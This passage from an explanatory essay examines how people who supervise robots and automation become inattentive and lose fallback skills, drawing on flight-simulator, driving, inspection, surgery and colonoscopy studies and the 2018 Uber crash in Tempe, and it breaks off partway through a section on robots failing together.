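Attention decays sooner than skills or equipment. A warehouse may take years to lose its hand-pickers, but in one flight simulation people began missing an automatic system's failures after about twenty minutes. If the same happens to robot supervisors, a company can keep them all and still lose much of the protection they provide.

### Complacency, automation bias, overtrust and social loafing

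Psychologists use four overlapping terms for this kind of inattention. Suppose a robot arm photographs the welds on bicycle frames and marks the cracked ones in red, and an inspector then checks the frames.

- Complacency is checking too seldom. The inspector examines one frame in twenty, although the robot misses enough cracks to justify examining one in five.
- Automation bias is using the robot's output in place of one's own judgement. The inspector passes a cracked weld because it has no red mark, or scraps a sound one because it has, though the weld is right in front of her.
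- Overtrust is a mistaken belief, and often the cause of overreliance. The inspector thinks the robot misses one crack in ten thousand, when it misses one in a hundred.
- Social loafing is making less effort on a shared job than one would make alone. The inspector may know exactly how often the robot errs, but she looks less hard because it has already looked and nobody will trace a missed crack back to her.

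A single missed crack can fit all four descriptions. The distinctions still matter, because telling the inspector the robot's true error rate may correct her overtrust but gives her no new reason to make an effort.

A robot's long run of success gives people several reasons to stop watching it. A check that finds nothing takes time and has no visible benefit, so an inspector checks less often. After the robot's red marks have agreed with her own judgement a thousand times, comparing the two seems pointless. Her beliefs about the robot come mostly from its successes, and if those all happened in good light on one type of frame, she may expect too much of it on another. A robot that seldom errs also leaves her little to contribute. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) cites research on human teams showing that people loaf more when a co-worker performs well, when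 their contributions overlap, and when nobody can tell who did what. All three conditions are common when someone rechecks a good robot's work.

### Steady performance and divided attention

The twenty-minute figure comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a personal computer. In the main set-up, they steered a simulated aircraft by hand, managed its fuel, and were supposed to catch the system malfunctions that an automatic monitoring routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed high or low for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

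After about twenty minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than people with the varying one. High reliability alone doesn't explain this, since some of the constant routines had low reliability throughout. It seems that people also stop watching a machine because it always behaves the same way, which is a problem for robot makers, who work hard to make their machines consistent.

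When monitoring was the only task, the effect disappeared and people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So people in the main set-up were able to monitor the routine, but neglected it when they had other things to do. Robot supervisors usually have other tasks too, particularly if one worker looks after ten machines and spends most of the shift clearing jams. Someone whose only task is to watch one robot might do better, though a two-hour laboratory session can't show how well people watch in the third month of a job. The simulated malfunctions were also frequent enough for the experimenters to count the misses within half an hour. Many robots fail far less often, which gives their supervisors even less practice at noticing failures.

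Evidence from cars supports this. A car with "Level 2" automation steers and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, but its driver must watch the road constantly. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that people in a driving simulator made their first relevant manoeuvre later with such a system than when driving by hand, and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers began to respond before they were forced to.

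Users of partly automated cars describe similar lapses on real roads in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. One forgot to nudge the steering wheel as required while listening to music or making a phone call, until the car beeped and switched the function off. Another said of the early days with the car, "I was just not paying attention". These accounts can't show how common such lapses are, and the second driver's inattention evidently didn't depend on the car having worked well for a long time.

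### Looking without noticing

A supervisor can watch a robot work and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, whose cars drove themselves very reliably but still needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to avoid by steering or braking. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

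Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers were told explicitly about the system's limits and their own responsibility, but neither measure prevented the crashes. Victor and his co-authors conclude that these drivers saw the object but didn't realize they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. In the terms above, this is overtrust, and a camera that tracks the driver's gaze would not detect it. Later track experiments in the same line of research support that explanation, because no drivers crashed when the car asked them to take over before the same event.

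The test track may have made the drivers less cautious, since few people expect a carmaker to put them in danger, or more alert, since people in an experiment expect something to happen. Nearly three quarters of the drivers avoided the crash, so the result doesn't mean that supervision is useless. But a company that relies on the driver as its last safeguard could hardly accept a failure rate of 28%.

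Cymek and her co-authors found a similar gap between looking and noticing when people checked a robot's work. They asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the experimenters could record which areas each student examined and for how long. About half the students worked alone. The others saw boards whose defects had supposedly already been marked by an industrial robot arm called Panda. The marks were correct and complete for the first three blocks of 80 pictures each. In the fourth block, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

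Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects, against 4.23 for students who worked alone, so they missed 34% of the defects instead of 15%. Yet both groups uncovered about as much of each board, spent about as long on it, and reported similar effort and a similar sense of responsibility for the result. The researchers suggest that the students who followed the robot kept up the routine of moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. Other researchers have observed something similar in airline pilots, who looked at the autopilot's mode display without noticing that the mode was wrong.

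The difference is less certain than it looks from the averages. The reported probability of getting such a result by chance, 0.029, appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same statistic gives about 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance, but the study needs repeating because its sample was only 42.

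It is also unclear which of the four terms fits. Cymek and colleagues tested for social loafing and found no reduction in the effort they could measure. The students may have loafed mentally, or they may have treated an unmarked board as a sound one, which would be automation bias. The problem also arises with human partners. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, people who double-checked a nearly faultless partner's work checked less and less, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

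The researchers think the laboratory setting may have hidden some of the loafing, because students who feel observed try harder than workers on an ordinary day. Other features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. Panda went from perfect to missing one defect in five without warning. That might happen on a real line after a software update or a change of product, but most machines don't decline that way. The experimenters had also decided beforehand which defects the robot would mark, so it never inspected anything.

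### Following a robot that has already erred

People who have become inattentive after a robot's run of success may not become careful again when they see it make a mistake, as an experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) suggests. Each participant first followed a robot to a room for what seemed to be the actual task. The robot guided half of them badly on the way. Then the experimenters set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke, and the robot indicated an escape route. All 26 participants followed it, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier.

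In further trials, the researchers looked for ways to break people's trust in the robot. Only errors during the emergency itself persuaded people to ignore it. Even then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, some followed it the wrong way, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

According to the Christian Science Monitor, the researchers considered several explanations that have little to do with trust in robots: the participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Many were university students, who may trust technology more than other people do. These reasons wouldn't apply to a guest in a burning hotel, so the experiment can't predict what share of guests would follow a robot. It does show that someone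 who has just seen a robot fail at a task may still rely on it for a similar and more serious one. People may too easily dismiss a single error as a fluke, whereas in the flight simulation the varying routine's performance changed repeatedly, which kept people alert.

### The death in Tempe

In the best-documented case of an inattentive robot supervisor, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. Uber paid the operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

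The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid hard stops for false alarms and give the operator time to take control. By then the car could no longer stop in time within its braking limit, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

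The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the collision. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier. A car at 45 miles an hour covers more than 500 metres in that time. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision.

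NTSB treats the operator's behavior as both rule-breaking and complacency. Its report describes deliberate distraction, and also calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car in control, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. In less than a year, Uber's occasional checks of its in-car videos had identified 18 other operators who broke the phone rule, and the company dismissed nine of them. People use phones in ordinary cars too, but few would look away for 26 seconds while steering.

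Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was switching itself off, and the operator took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to a prompt. In the crash, the alarm sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact, far too late for anyone to act. Uber needed her to handle the dangers that the software did not recognise and so could not warn her about.

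Uber had removed several other protections by then. For about five months, each car had carried one operator instead of two, after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. The second operator had also watched the road and, investigators noted, reminded the first of her job. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own software drove, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the emergency braking would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award for the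 last quarter of 2017.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

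The crash shows that a trained employee with a lot at stake can stop watching, which answers the objection that the students in laboratory studies had nothing at stake and so behaved differently from trained staff. One crash can't establish how often paid supervisors stop watching. This operator had at least three weeks' training, which covered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and included the instruction to keep her hands just above the wheel. She could lose her job for using a phone, and a life depended on her attention.

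### How many errors get through

The NTSB investigators summarise the research bluntly: the better the automation, the more likely its operator is to become complacent and miss a failure. It doesn't follow that better automation is more dangerous. An error does harm only if the robot makes it and the person misses it, so the rate of missed errors is the robot's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the person fails to catch. Here is the calculation for a robot that makes errors in 1% of its operations, and for two improved versions whose supervisor pays less attention:

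| Robot's error rate | Share the supervisor catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 0.07% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.35% |

With the tenfold improvement, the supervisor catches a much smaller share of the errors, but only about a third as many get through as before. If the error rate only halves, the number that get through rises by three quarters. At an error rate of about 0.29%, the number is the same as before. In general, more errors get through when the share the supervisor misses grows by a larger factor than the robot's error rate shrinks.

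In this calculation, the harm from inattention is limited. A supervisor who catches 80% of errors misses 20%, so if she stops looking, she misses five times as many. If the robot now makes less than a fifth as many errors as it used to, fewer will get through with nobody watching than when she gave the old robot her full attention. If she used to catch 99%, the robot would have to make less than a hundredth as many. Inattention therefore does the most harm when the supervisor was very good and the robot has improved only a little.

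In the circuit-board experiment, for example, students working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects and missed around 19. The robot marked all but five, and the students who checked after it caught an average of 3.3 of those. If they left the correct marks in place, only 1.7 defects got through on average. The robot and an inattentive student together therefore missed far fewer defects than an attentive student alone, and fewer than the robot would have missed with no one checking it. This result depends on how accurate the experimenters made the robot, but it shows why the students' real lapse in attention need not have mattered to a manufacturer.

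These percentages can mislead in three ways. If the tenfold improvement persuades a company to run three times as many operations, the errors that get through will equal 0.21% of the original number of operations, slightly more than at the start. A supervisor may also be least likely to catch the strangest of the remaining errors. Finally, the calculation assumes that everything else stays the same. In Tempe, Uber's designers had limited the car's own emergency braking partly because they expected the operator to act. Her inattention did more harm than it would have in a car that braked as hard as it could, because the designers had made her the main protection in that situation.

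### When checking less is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Someone with several things to watch can't watch them all constantly, and should look less often at the ones that seldom go wrong. Even if she divides her attention perfectly, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable machine fails. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often she should have checked and show that she checked less.

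A simple model gives a rough idea of how often to check a robot. Suppose a worker checks it every T minutes, and each failure continues until someone notices it. A failure then goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average. If each check costs c, failures occur at a rate of λ per minute, and each unnoticed minute costs h, the total cost per minute is c/T + λhT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2c/(λh)).

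Suppose a worker needs one minute to check a robot that fails once in an eight-hour shift, and each unnoticed minute of failure costs as much as a minute of her time. She should check about every 31 minutes. If the robot improves until it fails once in 100 shifts, she should check about every 310 minutes, or once or twice a shift. This gives her more time for other work and cuts the unnoticed minutes of failure per shift by nine tenths. Anyone who investigates a failure will probably still call her complacent, because the average failure will go unnoticed for more than two and a half hours instead of a quarter of an hour. If the improved robot ruined expensive parts when it failed, so that each unnoticed minute cost 100 times as much, she should go back to checking about every 31 minutes.

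The objection carries weight against the flight simulation, where people also had to steer and manage fuel. Neglecting the automatic routine might have been reasonable if it helped them with those tasks. But people who check sensibly should check more when there are more failures to catch, so those with a consistently poor routine should have watched it closely. Parasuraman and colleagues reported that people were worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant in general, which fits habit better than calculation.

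The objection that people are saving their attention for other tasks is weaker against the circuit-board study, because the students who missed more defects spent just as long looking and had no other task to attend to. The Volvo drivers who crashed weren't saving their attention for something else either, since they were looking straight at the obstacle.

The model doesn't apply when a failure causes harm within seconds. An attentive driver in Tempe had two to four seconds to react, so an operator who looked away for longer than that offered no protection. In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down seven times for at least three seconds each. No failure rate would make that a sensible way to supervise a car, because if the system had been reliable enough to justify it, Uber wouldn't have needed an operator. She also gained very little by looking away, and someone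 on the road bore the risk.

In slower work, a change in circumstances can often distinguish sensible checking from complacency. A worker who has adjusted her checks to the risk will check more often after a software update, when a new product arrives, or when someone has to work within the robot's reach, while a complacent worker will carry on as before. Sensible checking also requires a reasonable estimate of the failure rate, which a supervisor can seldom get from her own experience of a reliable robot. A car that needed rescuing once in every hundred trips would have a 48% chance of completing 73 in a row without trouble. Even a conscientious operator who rode along on all 73 could not tell from them how closely to watch the next.

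## How skills and fallback capacity are lost

A supervisor who checks a robot only as often as its failure rate justifies may be using her time well, but she is also getting out of practice. If the robot fails once a shift, she fixes it more than 200 times a year, but if it fails once in 100 shifts, she fixes it only two or three times a year and may forget how in between. Her employer then has one fewer person who can do the work when the robot can't.

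### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why automation leaves people badly prepared for the work that remains. It deals mainly with industrial plants where a computer ran the process until conditions became abnormal and a human operator had to take over.

She starts her argument with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be difficult, and the operator no longer gets daily practice from the easy ones.

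Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator who has only watched a screen for some years may have become a novice again. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects too far. If an operator who has lost her skill takes over, her overcorrections make the process swing, and she can't easily tell those swings from the fault she is trying to fix. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual.

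Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which a classroom course can't fully replace. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. A remote worker who answers a call from a stuck warehouse robot has the same problem, since she sees a heap of boxes but not how it formed.

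The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, so they have skills that later operators can no longer learn on the job. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. A plant could therefore work well for twenty years and then develop problems when its first supervisors retire. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

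Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and did no experiment of her own. She also limited her argument. If a process can shut down simply and cheaply, she recommended making the shutdown automatic, so that nobody needs the skill to rescue it. If a failure does its harm within seconds, even a skilled operator can't help, so the response must be automatic or the plant shouldn't be built. The ironies matter most when a machine can't just stop and people have a few minutes to act. Most warehouse robots can stop where they are, but if a surgical robot stops partway through, someone still has to finish the operation.

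### What airline pilots forgot

An aircraft in flight can't just stop either, and pilots have used automation long enough for researchers to test its effects. Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator and took away some of their automatic aids (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours each. All had thoroughly practised flying on basic instruments in training, but only two still did so at least sometimes with every aid off. None kept in practice at navigating by radio beacon, the older method that the flight management computer has largely replaced.

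The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer, they left their assigned course in only one of 48 cases. They missed an assigned speed in seven of 48 cases, compared with four with the autopilot on, a difference that could be due to chance. They flew worst by hand when they broke off a landing with some of the aids still on, missing their speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with two of 32 with the aids off.

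The pilots found it much harder to keep track of the flight. Without the computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant navigation error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not respond correctly. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, although another altimeter in the cockpit was correct. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots slowed or climbed until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least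 four times.

This pattern fits a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. Hand control lasted well, but memory for procedures and awareness of position had deteriorated. Casner's team had no earlier measurements of their own pilots and no comparison group who flew without automation, so their results alone can't separate what the pilots had forgotten from what they had never done well. Their test was also harsher than a normal flight, because the copilot was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

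Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors, and this accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. That figure is rough because there were only 16 pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who mentally follow what the computer does keep their skills better, but inattentive people may also navigate worse in any cockpit.

If the same holds for robots, a supervisor who takes over a stuck machine by remote control may quickly regain her steering skills. She may have more trouble working out which step the robot had reached, what must happen next and which of two conflicting sensor readings is correct. An employer who tests only whether she can still steer will then overestimate how ready she is.

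### Surgeons who get too little practice

The pilots had at least learned to fly without the aids, but a robot can also prevent people from learning a job in the first place. The management scholar Matt Beane found this in American teaching hospitals. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), he spent two years comparing how trainee surgeons learned open and robotic surgery at five hospitals, and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more.

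An open operation usually needs two people, so the senior surgeon has to let the trainee take part. With the robot, one surgeon controls all the instruments from a console and can operate alone. Trainees either held a tool that cleared smoke and fluid or watched from a second console. They got "ten to twenty times less practice", Beane says in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020). The practice was also worse, because senior surgeons constantly corrected them and took back control. One trainee, in The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, compared this to sitting in the corner in a dunce's cap.

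A minority of surgical trainees became competent by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic technique early and got less general training as a result. They spent long hours on simulators, watched operations on YouTube, and operated near the limit of their ability with little of the supervision that hospital policy required. The other trainees finished with the same legal right to operate by robot.

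These robots took over no decisions, but they disrupted how trainees became experts because surgeons no longer needed a second pair of hands. A robot that also did the surgeon's part would presumably leave trainees even less to do. Beane relied on observation and interviews and did not measure whether patients fared worse, so the study is better evidence about how trainees lose practice than about the resulting harm.

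Beane's study also documents how a workplace that uses robots can lose capacity without cutting jobs. The hospital has as many trainees as before, and they graduate with the same licence, but Beane found that the supply of experts was shrinking relative to demand. Counting staff or licences would not reveal this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise a similar concern in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* about software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. People who learn a job by handing it to such a program may never acquire the knowledge they need to supervise it.

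### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The most discussed recent evidence of lost skill also comes from medicine, though it concerns software rather than a robot. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Image-recognition software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors performed without the software after getting used to it.

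Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors in the study averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of patients examined without it in the three months after. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it.

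However, the study was not an experiment on deskilling, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without the software. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers still found the decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no record of how long each inspection took, and for more than a third of the patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

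One of the study's own figures makes it more plausible that the patients changed. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. If the software helps and the patients were similar, the doctors' skills must have declined so much that even with its help they did no better than before. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, both later rates would be low without any loss of skill, and the gap between them would be the software's usual benefit. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming the software alone. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and treats the result as an early signal.

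A larger study has since not found the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before they used the software and in 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after. Neither group's change from before to after was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

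Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. In that case, doctors who use the software form a habit that fades after they stop, rather than losing an ability. The studies also counted different things. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so any extra misses were probably among less advanced growths, some of which would have been too small to count in the Norwegian study. And the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

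Even a temporary loss of skill could matter for a fallback, because when robots stop without warning, people have to take over that day, before they've had the few weeks of manual work that would bring them back to normal. But automation doesn't always weaken the skills of people who learn with it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with computer-aided detection software later did better on quality measures, though they studied only six doctors. The software left the instrument in the trainee's hands, unlike the surgical robot.

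### Losses that no individual notices

Testing individual workers can reveal lost skills, such as a pilot's poor navigation in a simulator, but it can't reveal that their employer has sold the spare equipment or that the local college has stopped teaching the job. A hypothetical dairy farm illustrates how these losses combine.

A dairy farm has 180 cows and a milking parlour, where four people attach the milking machine to each cow. The farmer buys three milking robots. A cow walks up to a robot when she is ready, and its arm finds her teats and attaches the cups. The farmer keeps the parlour in case the robots fail, and for the first year he can return to it within hours.

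Then one of the milkers retires and the farmer doesn't advertise the vacancy. Two more leave over the next few years. Other farms in the area have also bought robots, so the agricultural college closes its course in parlour work for lack of students, which affects even the farms that never bought a robot. The parlour's handbook is still in the office, but it describes a vacuum pump the farmer has since replaced. When a dealer offers a fair price for the idle equipment, he sells it. He later extends the barn over the empty parlour and arranges the gates and passages to suit the robots. By then most of the herd has never stood in a parlour, and he has been choosing cows whose udders the robot's arm can reach easily.

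If a software fault now stops all three robots, he has about a day before the cows are in pain and at risk of infection. Milking them by hand, at ten minutes a cow, would take 30 hours of labour per round, and he would have to find people who knew how. A neighbour might milk some of the herd if she hasn't also sold her parlour.

These losses take different amounts of time to reverse. The farmer might find a new worker in a month, but a new parlour could take most of a year. Some losses also have to be reversed in order, since he can't train anyone in parlour work until he has a parlour. The farm's replacement time is therefore at least as long as the slowest repair, and longer when one repair has to wait for another. If the farmer kept three skilled milkers on the payroll but sold the parlour, they couldn't take over from the robots until he had a new one.

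### One hundred operators

Unfilled vacancies can remove a workforce without anyone deciding to do so. A port that automates its cranes might start with 100 people who can work them by hand. If 10% of those remaining leave each year and the port replaces none of them, 90 are left after one year, about 59 after five, and about 35 after ten. If the port needs 60 operators to keep urgent cargo moving, it has too few by the end of the fifth year.

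The port could train new operators, but it needs existing ones to teach them. Suppose a course takes six months, half the operators can teach while the others work, each teacher takes one trainee, and people keep leaving at the same rate. The number of operators grows by about 45% with each course.

| Years without recruitment | Operators left | Courses needed to get back to 100 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
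| 5 | 59 | 2 | 1 year |
| 10 | 35 | 3 | 1.5 years |
| 20 | 12 | 6 | 3 years |
| 30 | 4 | 9 | 4.5 years |

On these assumptions, each further decade without recruitment adds a year and a half to the recovery time, while the automated cranes work as well as before.

The table's figures are optimistic. They hold only if someone who last worked a crane by hand nine years ago can still teach it, enough people apply, and the cranes still have manual controls. They are also averages. People hired in the same year may all retire at about the same time, so a reserve that looks adequate can disappear within two or three years. If everyone who could work the cranes by hand has gone, the port must relearn the work from old manuals or bring in operators from elsewhere.

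Six months isn't unusually long to train for difficult work. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that a trainee needs 325 colonoscopies to reach an adequate detection rate in male patients and 539 in female patients. At ten a week, that would take about eight months for male patients and a year for female patients. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so former operators would probably need less time than beginners, which is a reason to keep in touch with those who leave.

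### Suppliers and rivals

An owner who notices these losses may still find it too expensive to reverse them. The dairy farmer's robots take parts and software from one maker. Suppose that changing to another make would cost him £300,000, including new gates and the weeks the cows need to adjust. When the service contract comes up for renewal, the maker can raise the price by up to £30,000 a year over ten years before switching would save him money. If the contract lets only the maker's technicians read the fault records and open the machines, his staff also miss the chance to learn from each breakdown.

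Competition makes a reserve hard to keep. Suppose a reserve of crane operators costs the port £2 million a year and would prevent all the harm from a long stoppage, which happens on average once in 20 years. Without the reserve, a stoppage would cost the port £30 million and its customers another £30 million. Averaged over 20 years, the port would lose £1.5 million a year, which is less than the reserve costs, but the port and its customers together would lose £3 million a year. The reserve is therefore worth its cost to them together, but not to the port alone unless the customers help to pay for it.

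Now suppose the port would have to pay the whole £60 million. Keeping the reserve is then the better choice over the long run, but a rival that keeps no reserve can still charge less in any year when no stoppage occurs. If the risk of a stoppage is 5% each year, the rival has a 60% chance of going ten years without one. By then the port with the reserve may have lost its customers, or its owners may have replaced the manager who insisted on the reserve.

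A warehouse or port that competes mainly on price will find it difficult to keep idle people and equipment for a failure that its competitors have not prepared for either. Hospitals and navies do not compete on price in the same way, and some customers will pay extra for a supplier that can keep operating through a failure.

### Which lost skills matter

Many skills can be lost without harm. Few drivers can start a car with a hand crank, and hardly anyone wishes they could. Practice takes time, and an employer who tried to preserve every old skill would waste much of it. Skills also change, and a worker who no longer loads parts may have become good at working out why a robot keeps dropping them.

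An employer can find out which skills the fallback requires by supposing that the robots have stopped and listing what people would have to do until the robots work again. For a lawn-mowing robot, the list is very short, because the grass can wait for the repair. On the dairy farm, someone must milk the cows within a day, but nobody needs to know how to do it by hand if the farmer keeps a portable milking machine and a generator. People do need to know how to attach the cups, calm a cow that has only been milked by a robot, and recognise an infected udder. That last skill is easy to leave off the list, because milkers used to check for infection as they worked and it was never a separate job.

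The same exercise can be used to rank the skills that Casner and colleagues tested. Pilots need to navigate by radio beacon only if the flight computer fails, but they need to recognise a false altimeter reading whenever an altimeter fails, even if the computer is working. If there is time to practise only one of these skills, recognising the false reading is the more important one.

Some skills remain useful even when nobody will do the job by hand again. Bainbridge pointed out that a person can't monitor a process without knowing how it ought to behave. A furniture factory may never return to spraying varnish by hand, but someone has to be able to tell a good finish from one that will peel in a year, or the factory will learn about bad finishes only when customers complain.

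Surgery is a harder case because using robots makes the fallback skill, open surgery, rarer. If a robotic operation goes wrong, the surgeon may have to open the patient and finish by hand. In Beane's study, the trainees who learned the robot best did so at the expense of general training, so they may be less prepared for this than their seniors. As hospitals do more of an operation by robot, trainees also see fewer open versions of it to learn from.

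## Failures that stop many robots at once

A shared failure stops many robots at once because they have the same software, supplier or surroundings. A fallback that copes well with robots failing one at a time may be far too small for a shared failure. For example, if one surgical robot fails and the surgeon is out of practice at open surgery, the hospital can usually call a colleague who isn't, but if every robot of that make stopped on the same morning, those colleagues would be busy with their own patients.

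### Why robots fail together

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. One runs a red light because she slept badly and another because he is arguing with a passenger, and neither mistake makes a third driver more likely to make one. Fog, flu or a strike can affect thousands of drivers at once, but even in fog some slow down sooner than others.

If cars run the same program and it can't recognise a certain arrangement of traffic cones, every car that meets that arrangement is liable to make the same mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that three driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, entered the same closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco in November 2026. Six months earlier, seven had driven between the cones into closed freeway lanes on a single day. According to Freedom Bunker's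 *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), Waymo then recalled its entire fleet of 3,871 vehicles, including those that had never met such a zone.

Shared software also has the advantage that engineers can correct an error in every car with one update, whereas a lesson one human driver learns mostly doesn't reach other drivers. Waymo sent out an update and its cars returned to the freeways in July, but the November incidents suggest that the update left the error only partly fixed in every car.

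Robots can also fail at the same time even when their software works as intended. They may depend on the same data connection or electricity grid, or on the same few people to help when they get stuck.

### The same average with a much worse day

Suppose a company has 4,000 driverless vehicles, and each is out of action on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, about four are out on an average day. If they always fail together, all 4,000 are out on one day in 1,000 and none on the other days, which also averages four a day. In the table, 20 recovery crews can each clear one vehicle an hour.

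| | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number out of action | 4 a day | 4 a day |
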